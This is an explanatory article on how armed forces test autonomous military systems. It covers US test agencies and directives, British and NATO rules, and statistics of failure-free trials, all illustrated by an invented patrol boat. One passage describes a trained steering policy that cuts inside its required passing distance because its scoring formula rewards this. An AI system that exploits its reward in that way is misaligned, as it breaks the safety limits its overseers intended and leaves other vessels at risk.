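# Developmental and operational testing of autonomous military systems

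## What military testers do, and what autonomy changes

An autonomous military system is a vehicle, vessel, aircraft or weapon that can decide and act without human intervention during part or all of its task. Armed forces test these systems in the same two ways as their other major equipment. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still designing and building the system, to find faults and check that it meets its specification. Operational testing comes later and checks whether the system works for its mission when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions.

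Developmental and operational testing both evolved around machines with a person at the controls. A tester evaluating a patrol boat judged its hull, engines and radar, and could rely on the navy's training schools to produce a crew that avoided collisions. When software steers the boat, the tester also has to judge how well the software avoids collisions.

### Two questions for two groups of testers

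Developmental testers check whether engineers built the system correctly. In the US Air Force, they test components, subsystems, hardware and software integration, and production quality, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). They compare the results with the contract's requirements. If the contract calls for a radar that detects a small boat at five kilometres, they put such a boat at that distance and see whether the radar detects it. The testers are engineers and specialist crews who know the system well and can choose the test conditions.

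Operational testers ask whether a military unit can do its job with the system. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of fitness for use by "typical military users". Typical users matter because a specialist may get good results from a console that a tired young sailor misreads. For much the same reason, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) allows the developer's employees to join an operational test only in the roles they will have once the system is in service.

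A boat can meet every requirement in its contract and still fail operational testing, perhaps because the wave-height requirement was written for calmer water. For aircraft, the Air Force has traditionally run developmental and operational testing as separate phases. A design that fails developmental testing goes back to the engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and goes back to the engineers if it fails there. The National Academies conclude that this separation worked well for most Air Force weapons for some 70 years but fails for AI. A model in service will encounter conditions that were absent from its training data, and its developers will then retrain it, so the system is in the field and in development at the same time.

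The division also shields independent testers from the incentives of the people running the programme. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) explains that programme managers earn promotion by taking their programme to the next milestone, so they tend to treat defects as things to fix later and have a reason to keep bad news from Congress. A "scoring conference" of six to eight people, some of them representing the programme manager, decides which mishaps in a test count against the system. Closer cooperation between the two groups of testers may suit software that changes every month, but it also brings the independent testers closer to people with a stake in the result.

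### Who runs the tests

Until 1983 each American service ran its operational tests by its own rules, with little oversight from the Pentagon. The testing agencies often answered to the developers, which began to draw strong criticism in the late 1960s. In 1971 Congress required the Department of Defense to report operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign operational testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. These became the service operational test agencies, each of which reports directly to the chief of its service. Reviews by GAO, the audit office of Congress, cover the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force's agency, AFOTEC.

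Congress went further in 1983 and created the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. According to the National Research Council, a main reason was the incentive to conceal unfavourable data. The service agencies still plan and conduct the trials, while the Director's staff approve the plans for major programmes, monitor the work and report on it independently. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give both Houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. The Director can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The law bars the Director from any responsibility for developmental testing other than giving advice. Large staff cuts in 2025, the subject of GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), have reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

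Developmental testing has no watchdog of that kind. Contractors and the services' own test centres do most of the testing. The Air Force Test Center, which dates from 1951, is one of the largest, and its wing at Edwards Air Force Base in California flies more than 1,900 test missions a year. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering supervises developmental testing across the department through an office for Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments. According to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page, the office held its first workshop on autonomy in 2015 and others in 2019 and 2022. In September 2025 it published its advice at length in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

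The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of 5 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes the newer name as a secondary designation.

Britain relies more on a contractor. QinetiQ, a company that grew out of the Ministry of Defence's research agency, runs many of the military test ranges under a long-term agreement. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gives the ministry scientific advice, and the army, navy and air force have trials units in which service personnel try out equipment. Britain has no statutory equivalent of the American Director.

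### What the testers judge

An invented example is an uncrewed patrol boat, about twelve metres long, that watches the approaches to a naval harbour. It has to keep clear of other traffic, classify the vessels it meets (ferry, trawler, yacht, warship) and report them to a station ashore, where one operator supervises several such boats. The boat is unarmed.

American operational testers report on four qualities defined in the 2024 Department of Defense instruction. Effectiveness is how well a unit with the boat can carry out its missions. Suitability is how satisfactorily the unit can keep and use the boat in the field, which includes reliability, maintenance, training and the design of the controls. Survivability is whether the boat and any people aboard survive an enemy attack, by gunfire or through the boat's software, and whether they can then resume the mission. Lethality is how well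 a weapon can destroy or disable its target, so it would apply to this boat only if the navy armed it. Safety is one of more than a dozen considerations listed under suitability, along with documentation and transportability. That placement made some sense when safety depended mostly on a trained crew.

Verification and validation are easy to confuse, partly because different fields use the words differently. Verifying a system means checking it against its written specification, while validating it means checking it against the need the specification was meant to capture. For example, a specification might require a boat to stay at least 500 metres from any vessel it passes. A boat that does this meets the specification, but if it has to work in a harbour channel 300 metres wide, it will fail validation because it can never pass another vessel there. People who build simulations use "validation"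 to mean checking that the simulation resembles the real world, and machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean examples they hold back to tune a model during training.

The boat's safety depends on how likely it is, in its surroundings, to injure people or damage things. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the boat will behave acceptably in its intended use. A boat can be safe even if nobody has the evidence to show it. The Department of Defense guidebook similarly distinguishes trustworthiness, which testers can measure in a system, from trust, a state of mind that varies between sailors.

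### Automatic, autonomous and AI-enabled systems

A bilge pump that starts when water lifts a float is automatic, and so is an autopilot that holds a compass heading, because each has one simple response to one kind of input. The boat becomes autonomous when its owners delegate a task to it, such as patrolling the approaches until dawn, and let it choose how to do the task. The guidebook uses "autonomy" to mean this delegation and treats artificial intelligence as one means of carrying it out. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data without explicit programming, is one kind of AI.

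A system can use AI without being autonomous, or be autonomous without using AI. A program that sorts photographs of ships for an analyst uses AI but is not autonomous, because it takes no action. A boat that steers itself entirely by rules its engineers wrote is autonomous but may contain no machine learning. Most real designs will combine learned components with written rules. The guidebook's example is a driverless delivery vehicle with a learned vision component and a route planner that might run on written rules. The amount of autonomy can also change from minute to minute. The vehicle drives itself on a clear road, then pulls over at roadworks and calls for a remote driver.

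### The patrol boat under written rules

For collision avoidance, the boat's engineers can start from the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When the courses of two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid passing ahead. The regulations require action "in ample time". A master mariner knows what that means, but the engineers have to give the computer numbers. They might require the boat to give way to a vessel crossing from starboard whenever the two would otherwise pass within 500 metres.

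The program can work this out with school geometry. Let r be the other vessel's position relative to the boat, and v its velocity relative to the boat. If neither changes course or speed, they will be closest after a time t = −(r · v) / |v|², at a distance of |r + vt|. Suppose the boat is heading north at 10 metres per second, and a freighter 2,000 metres east and 2,000 metres north of it is heading west at the same speed. Then r = (2000, 2000) and v = (−10, −10), which gives t = 40,000 / 200 = 200 seconds and a distance of zero, so the two are on course to collide. Since the freighter is to starboard, the program turns the boat to the right and passes behind it.

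This is specified behaviour, and a tester can follow it on paper. The requirement leads to a design document, the document names a function, and a line in that function compares a distance with 500. The tester can feed the function 499 metres and then 501 and see whether its output changes. If the boat passes a freighter at 300 metres in a trial, the tester can work backwards through the same chain to find whether the radar gave a wrong position, the function made a wrong comparison or the rudder stuck.

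Even so, the rules can be wrong. In an example from the Department of Defense guidebook, engineers require a robot arm to touch no objects and also to pick up a tool. The boat's rules would conflict in the same way if one turned it to starboard and another kept it out of shallow water, in a channel with a mudbank on the starboard side. A careful reader can find that conflict before anyone launches the boat, but can't find every error. According to the guidebook, very large programs may be almost impossible to analyse fully even when they contain no machine learning.

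### The same boat with a trained policy

Suppose the developers replace the steering rules with a trained policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into rudder and throttle commands. They run it through many simulated encounters and award it points for good outcomes. After each batch, a training program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have earned more points. The developers stop training when the scores are high enough and freeze the weights, and what the boat then does near a freighter is learned behaviour.

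A tester can still inspect the scoring formula, the set of simulated encounters and the code of the training program. Tracing the requirement through these leads to a file of perhaps several million weights. None of the weights represents 500 metres, and no line of code checks whether the other vessel is to starboard. According to the guidebook, the patterns a trained model uses depend on its training data as well as its design and code, so a tester cannot recover them by reading the design and code.

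The scoring formula doesn't settle what the boat will do either. Suppose the developers deduct one point for every ten seconds of delay and five points for passing within 500 metres. If a proper detour would take 80 seconds, it loses eight points, so the policy with the best score cuts inside the limit and loses five. The developers can raise the penalty, and probably should, but nobody can tell by reading the weights whether the new policy will keep its distance everywhere.

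Learned components can also rely on the wrong feature. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle that was supposed to recognise stop signs stops for any object of a particular shade of red. A patrol boat trained only on large white ferries might misidentify a small green one. This risk exists even in the boat with written steering rules. Engineers cannot specify in pixels what a trawler looks like, so the boat's vessel classifier is almost certain to be learned.

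Written rules tend not to cover cases such as five vessels converging at once, and the people who write requirements cannot foresee every situation the boat will meet. A trained policy may handle those situations better, but it is harder to test because the evidence has to come almost entirely from watching what it does. Some future systems may keep learning after delivery, and the guidebook notes that any test result for them describes the system only as it was when tested.

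### Observe, orient, decide, act

American testers use the observe, orient, decide and act (OODA) loop, a model from the study of air combat, to describe what an autonomous system does between sensing and moving. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it to describe how people fight. The Department of Defense guidebook applies it to an undersea vehicle, and it also fits the patrol boat.

The boat observes when its radar and cameras turn echoes and light into data. It orients when it combines those data with its charts and stored picture of its surroundings, and classifies an echo as a trawler on a certain course. It decides when it picks a manoeuvre, which may mean balancing the patrol route, the fuel reserve and the need to give way. It acts when the rudder moves and the hull, after a delay, begins to turn. The results change what the sensors pick up next, and the loop repeats. Observing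 and acting involve the physical world, while orienting and deciding happen entirely inside the computer, where outsiders have trouble seeing what happened.

Small faults grow as they pass around the loop. In the encounter with the freighter, the two vessels close at about 14 metres per second, so a radar track that is five seconds old misplaces the freighter by some 70 metres. A two-degree error in the bearing can add as much as 100 metres at that range. The boat could pass too close even if each error were within the radar's specification and the steering code had no faults.

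A mistake in orienting does more damage. The regulations require a powered vessel to keep clear of a boat that is fishing, whichever side it is on. Suppose a trawler with its nets out approaches from the left and the classifier labels it an ordinary motor vessel. The steering rules then keep the patrol boat on course, as they should for an ordinary motor vessel, but the trawler's skipper expects the patrol boat to turn. Classification, which looked like an intelligence task separate from safety, determines whether the two vessels collide in this encounter. This is why the guidebook warns that an integrated system can fail even when every component works.

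### Where the operator's work goes

On a crewed boat, a helmsman who notices that the radar disagrees with the view from the window can ignore the radar. According to the guidebook, removing the helmsman shifts much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid trouble, and someone now has to build that experience into the design. The tester has to establish that it is there, sometimes before anyone fully understands the hazards, which makes the tests themselves more dangerous. A single uneventful voyage can't prove that there is no hazard, although one collision is enough to prove that there is. The developmental test office surveyed participants in its 2022 workshop, and these specialists, who have to do the work, considered safety the most critical challenge in testing autonomy.

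How much responsibility moves is open to dispute. The guidebook's claim is strongest about engineering work, and the guidebook treats moral and legal accountability for an autonomous system's conduct as uncertain. A commander still chooses to send the boat into a crowded strait. The navy can also keep a person involved, either "in the loop", where the boat waits for approval, or "on the loop", where someone watches and can step in.

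Human supervision shifts less of the burden back to the user than one might expect. The guidebook gives the example of missile defence, where an operator may have too little time to respond, may trust the machine blindly, or may refuse to trust it at all. The patrol boat's operator has 200 seconds before the freighter arrives, must also watch other boats, and may lose the radio link. Before counting the operator as a safeguard, a tester has to find out whether the warning comes early enough, whether the screen shows the danger clearly, and what the boat does if nobody responds.

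Military plans leave many assumptions unstated because people can fill them in. An order to patrol the harbour approaches doesn't mention Sunday's sailing regatta, because any coxswain would know to allow for it. For an uncrewed boat, someone has to write a rule about regattas or include them in the training, and a tester has to think to check whether they did.

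## What the rules require testers to show

American testers work under both binding rules and non-binding guidance. Statutes bind the whole Department of Defense, as do the department's own directives, instructions and manuals, although senior officials can grant exceptions. Programme managers do not have to follow the advice in guidebooks.

Two of the binding documents deal directly with autonomy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) covers autonomy in weapons. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, whether or not they carry weapons.

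### Which systems the directive covers

The department issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only the targets an operator has selected. The directive does not cover mines, cyber tools or unarmed vehicles such as the harbour patrol boat.

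Suppose the navy mounts a gun on the boat. The boat is a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator ashore picks each target, and an autonomous one if the boat picks them. The directive's testing requirements apply in both cases. Only the autonomous version may also need approval from senior officials, and some autonomous weapons are exempt. The main exemptions cover operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or uncrewed vessels against equipment rather than people. A gun that shot down drones attacking the boat could qualify, but not if it also picked out people to fire at.

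The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that still lacks a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news outlet NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). If that means a person approves each target, the text does not support it. Testers therefore have to find out what an autonomous weapon does when nobody intervenes.

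### Testing before and after a change

The directive requires verification and realistic testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, break off or get further input from the operator. It must be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. These requirements apply however a weapon is bought, including through rapid prototyping, and even if the Pentagon's operational test office does not oversee it.

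Some of the requirements are especially relevant to learned behaviour. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and verify that any AI is robust "according to design requirements". The directive refers readers to the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan for the meaning of "robust AI". In April 2026, 29 of that plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, according to a GAO report covered in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data, because a fault that appears in service may need urgent correction.

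Each correction produces a new version, and the directive has rules for testing it. These rules are based on operating states, the conditions a system can be in at a given moment. An armed patrol boat might have states for patrolling, giving way, tracking a suspect vessel, waiting for the operator and firing. A state transition matrix records which state can follow which. If an update let the boat go from tracking to firing without waiting for the operator, the matrix would change. The operational test office can order extra tests of any new or revised state, and a change to the matrix may require repeating the operational test of the whole system.

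This works well for specified behaviour, because engineers write the states down. But retraining a policy can alter every weight in the network without changing the list of states. The boat would still switch from patrolling to giving way, but it might start its turn ten seconds later. A broader provision in the directive should cover this. It requires testers to check after any change that critical safety features have not degraded, using automated tools such as simulation where they can. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for new tests. It is still a matter of judgement how many of the old tests to repeat.

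### Approval by senior officials

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval twice. For the first approval, before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review mostly plans. The design must allow for human judgement, keep engagements within limits of time and place, and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Test plans must be good enough to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability, to a standard that reflects the harm an unintended engagement could do.

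The second review comes before fielding, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the research chief as a reviewer. By then, tests must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A monitoring system must be in place, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions on and off. Lawyers examine the weapon at both reviews. "Fielding" means operational use, so a prototype can take part in trials and exercises without the second approval.

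In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing requirements, which are in a separate section.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later differ "substantially" from those approved. The directive gives no measure of "substantially". A working group that includes a representative of the operational test office can advise a service on whether a review is necessary, but only if the service asks. A team that retrains its model every month would have good reason to treat each change as minor, even though after a year the weapon might differ substantially from the one approved.

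Very little is public about how the reviews work in practice, so outsiders cannot check how much test evidence the reviewers have accepted as sufficient. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that no weapon had needed a review as of 2019. Later in 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

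### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the President ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan argued for a narrower revision in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version since then, so this section describes the January 2023 requirements.

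The memorandum calls for both "rigorous" testing and faster adoption, and leaves the department to reconcile the two. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to ask the Secretary of Defense what would offset the risks if the revision compressed testing and verification. Michael Horowitz, the former official responsible for updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to put reliability first. His confidence has some basis, since troops do not want a weapon that might attack them. But before any troops see the weapon, programme managers feel pressure to shorten tests because their promotions depend on reaching the next milestone.

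In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the review process into law, so the department could no longer change it by rewriting its own directive. The bill would also specify criteria for verification and testing. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require the operational test office to ensure that weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions, and the department to record failures and near misses. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft still needed the votes of both chambers. The previous year's defence act had already required the department to develop standards for its use of AI, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*.

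### What the manual adds

The directive requires a service to test its weapons rigorously but gives little detail about how. Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, gives more detail. It also covers unarmed systems, so it applies to the patrol boat. The manual governs operational testing and live-fire testing, in which testers attack a system to see what survives. For AI, an attack can mean corrupting the training data or showing the sensors something designed to fool them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for the programmes the office oversees.

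The manual lists what every programme's test strategy must contain. A data card describes where a dataset came from and how people collected and labelled it. A model card describes a trained model's purpose, performance and limits. For the boat's vessel classifier, the data card might show that most of the photographs came from one port in summer, and the model card might show that nobody has measured the classifier's performance at night.

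The strategy must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose testers run the classifier on 200 vessels, 40 of them trawlers. It labels 36 vessels as trawlers, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 30/36, or 83 per cent, and its recall is 30/40, or 75 per cent. Its accuracy, the share of all 200 vessels that it sorts correctly into trawlers and others, is 92 per cent. Even with this high accuracy, the classifier misses a quarter of the trawlers, which the boat may then fail to avoid.

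Three more of the required items concern the system as a whole: a strategy for evaluating how well people and the machine work together, a strategy for evaluating safety in the functions that depend on AI, and a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may call for further tests. The manual leaves most of the content of these documents to the programme, so a thin safety strategy could formally comply.

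Detailed test plans have to record when, how and how often the developers train each model, and whether they train it during the test. Because training is partly random, two runs on the same data can produce different networks, and a result means little unless testers know which network produced it. Under the manual, a programme "may" include tests of a model by itself, but it "must" evaluate the model after integration with the rest of the system and its human users.

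The manual's most useful provision for testers may be the one on access. The programme manager must give the test team the developer's datasets, the trained models and the rights to use them. Testers are also to help shape the contract so that it gives them access to the developer's computing environment and enough detail about the training settings to check the developer's own performance figures. They keep one set of test data hidden from the developer. If the government signs the contract before considering these rights, the company may later charge heavily for them or refuse to grant them, and testers will be able to judge the system only by observing its behaviour.

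### The kinds of AI the manual leaves out

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, because test procedures for it are the most mature. The manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department intends to update it once test procedures for those types have matured. It is unclear whether the department had done so by late 2026.

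The manual sets binding test procedures for the patrol boat's ship classifier, which learned from labelled photographs. It excludes the steering policy, which learned by earning points in simulated encounters (reinforcement learning), leaving it with no binding test procedures. It is unclear from the wording whether the manual excludes only the steering policy or the whole boat.

Excluded systems still need testing. The law requires an operational test for major programmes, the department's general instruction on operational testing applies, and an armed system must also meet the directive. For a steering policy, however, no binding document requires the programme to produce a model card, hand over the simulated encounters and the scoring formula, or report how the policy changes between training runs. A careful test team will ask for all this anyway, but it will have a weaker claim to it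 if the developer objects.

The gap matters more because the excluded methods are not rare. Software trained by reinforcement learning has already flown the Air Force's X-62A, an experimental jet. The White House memorandum calls for national security staff to get the most advanced commercial generative AI models "without delay". The manual is also not quite consistent in excluding generative models, because it tells planners to allow for "hallucinations", a fault of those models that its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

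The memorandum gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standardised methods for testing and verifying AI, some of which may be classified. It also defines the qualities that AI should have. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance "outside intended operating conditions". This is harder to show than reliability under the directive, which calls for testing within a system's defined uses. Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the new standard precise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The definitions are clear enough, but none gives the level of performance a system has to reach.

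### Guidebooks for developmental testers

The manual deals with operational and live-fire testing, so it has little to offer engineers who are still building a system. The Pentagon's developmental test office partly filled this gap in 2025 with two guidebooks, one on AI-enabled systems in February and one on autonomous systems in September. Testers can apply the September guidebook's observe, orient, decide and act loop both to a boat steered by reinforcement learning and to one steered by written rules.

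Neither guidebook is binding, because neither belongs to the department's system of directives, instructions and manuals. The office can therefore revise its advice faster than a rule that many other offices must agree to, which is useful because a fixed method for testing learned behaviour might be out of date within a year. But when a programme is late and short of money, testers can't insist that it follow the advice. A programme manager can make parts of a guidebook binding on a company by writing them into its contract.

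### British and NATO rules

Britain's closest counterpart is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, whose first part appeared in November 2024. Publications in this series usually have mandatory direction in one part and guidance in another. JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including unarmed systems, and turns the ministry's ethical principles for AI into duties for the people who run projects. Senior officers responsible for AI oversee how their own parts of the ministry apply it.

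It works alongside Britain's existing safety rules, which rest on a different idea from the American ones. Those in charge of a military activity must reduce the risk to life until it is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the money and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. For the most dangerous activities, a named duty holder is personally accountable for that judgement. Even if a British patrol boat had passed all its tests, the team behind it would have to explain why it had not added another radar or set a lower speed limit.

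NATO's rules are much less detailed. Its AI strategy, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, commits them to principles of responsible use. Under the reliability principle, which closely resembles the Pentagon's, an AI application should have well-defined uses, and its safety, security and robustness should be tested within those uses throughout its life. The strategy is a political commitment, and it leaves certification largely to existing national and NATO procedures.

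### Who decides what is safe enough

None of these documents sets a numerical limit on how often an autonomous system may cause harm. The directive comes nearest, by making the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". A limit would be hard to choose because the directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. It expressly rejects the lowest possible risk as the goal, since a weapon could achieve that by never firing.

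There are good reasons not to set a single numerical threshold. A risk that is acceptable on an empty test range is unacceptable in a ferry channel, and a boat defending a port under attack may justify more risk than one on a routine patrol. But if no threshold is fixed before officials see the results, they can persuade themselves that whatever the weapon achieved gives "sufficient confidence", particularly when they have waited years for it.

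Each programme sets its own numerical requirements. Under the manual, developers repeat training until a model meets its performance requirements, and the test team helps choose the measures. The directive also applies Military Standard 882E, the department's method for system safety, which ranks hazards by severity and likelihood and refers greater risks to more senior officials, who decide whether to accept them. The two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman make the final decision on an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions, while the navy's ordinary chain of acquisition officials decides on the unarmed patrol boat. Those navy officials could require, for example, no more than one close pass in 10,000 encounters, and the testers would then have to work out how many encounters they need to show that.

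## What a finite number of trials can prove

Suppose the navy will accept the patrol boat only if it fails on fewer than one mission in 100. A mission is one night's patrol, and the boat fails if it passes too close to another vessel even once. Testers can't observe the true failure rate directly, so they can only run missions, count the failures and work out which failure rates would make that count very unlikely.

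### The zero-failure formula

Let p be the navy's limit on the chance of failure per mission. A boat whose true chance of failure equals p completes one mission safely with probability 1 − p, and n missions in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A worse boat is less likely to manage it. If testers choose n so that (1 − p)ⁿ is at most 0.05, a boat at or beyond the limit has no more than a 5 per cent chance of a clean record. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of missions they need (the inequality turns round because ln(1 − p) is negative):

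n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1 in 100, this is −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, so the boat must complete 299 missions without a failure. A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many missions. The last column of the table assumes the navy has four prototypes that each complete one mission every night.

| Limit on failures | Failure-free missions | Time with four boats |
|---|---|---|
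| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 nights |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 2 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | more than 20 years |

After 299 missions without a failure, testers can report with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of failure per mission is below 1 in 100. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a system with a higher chance of failure would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of such a record. The result doesn't mean that the tested system has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the limit.

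A single failure makes the test much longer. To allow for one, testers must choose n so that the probability of no failures plus the probability of exactly one, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, is at most 0.05. For a limit of 1 in 100, that takes 473 missions instead of 299. If a scoring conference counts one mishap against the boat, the navy therefore has to run another 174 missions.

Testers also have to choose between the two plans before they start. If they plan for 299 missions but extend the test to 473 after seeing a failure, a boat at the limit gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

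Boats that meet the requirement can also fail the test. A boat that fails once in 200 missions fails half as often as the navy allows, but has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. A boat that fails once in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance. Developers therefore need a boat that fails far less often than the navy allows before they can expect to pass.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

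Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. The most critical equipment on an airliner is supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

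*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy day and night should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper assumes that the chance of failure stays constant from one input to the next, and notes that a varying chance would require even more testing.

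Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what a tester can predict from a clean record. If the tester has no other evidence, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Three months of clean patrols would give even odds of another three clean months. A tester who wanted even odds of a billion failure-free hours would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

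The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, used the zero-failure formula to calculate how far autonomous cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The answer was 275 million miles, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour.

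That is the best case, since real cars will have some fatal crashes. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really was 20 per cent safer would have only a 50 per cent chance of passing that test. Raising the chance to 80 per cent would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. These calculations assume the human death rate is known exactly, so they understate the miles needed.

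Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the estimate that driving 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Strigini (2025) replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use, and a developer has no mass fleet before approval. A navy with four prototypes is in the same position.

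Common failures are much easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock found that 1.6 million failure-free miles, a month's driving for their fleet, could show that self-driving cars crash no more often than human drivers. Military systems also often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, according to Littlewood and Strigini, because armed forces accept some risk of malfunction in return for technology that protects them from the enemy. A trial could show that the patrol boat meets a limit of 1 in 100, and a longer trial might show that it meets 1 in 1,000.

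What testing can show depends on the system, the other evidence about it and how much testing is practical. People sometimes quote a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set one in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. Fast computers have since made very long simulated tests practical, but testers then have to ask whether they can trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each run succeeded.

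### Independent trials

The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the system doesn't change between them, and the missions are a random sample of those the boat will meet in service. Strigini accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong for cars. He still finds the calculation useful as a best case, because a claim that isn't supported even under ideal assumptions won't be supported under realistic ones.

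Trials are independent if the result of one mission doesn't change the odds on the next. Suppose the 299 missions take place during 30 spells of weather, about ten nights each, and the boat's success depends entirely on the weather. The testers then have only 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 10. This problem is an old one, since a boat with badly written rules for heavy rain would also fail night after night until the rain stopped.

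Learned components make such clusters harder to see. The classifier may process many images of the same trawler each second, all in the same light and from almost the same angle. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes independence between a classifier's successive decisions as "only approximate, at best". If the classifier is sensitive to small changes in its input, it may misidentify the trawler whenever the sun is at a certain angle, then identify it correctly a few minutes later. A tester who counted each image as a separate trial would therefore greatly overestimate the evidence.

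An enemy can also cause failures to cluster. Every boat carries a copy of the same network, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the others, and the enemy will keep using it. Statisticians can allow for clustering if they have some idea of how strong it is. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that a run fails when the previous run failed. Trials against ordinary harbour traffic give a tester almost no information about what that chance would be against an enemy.

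### An unchanged system

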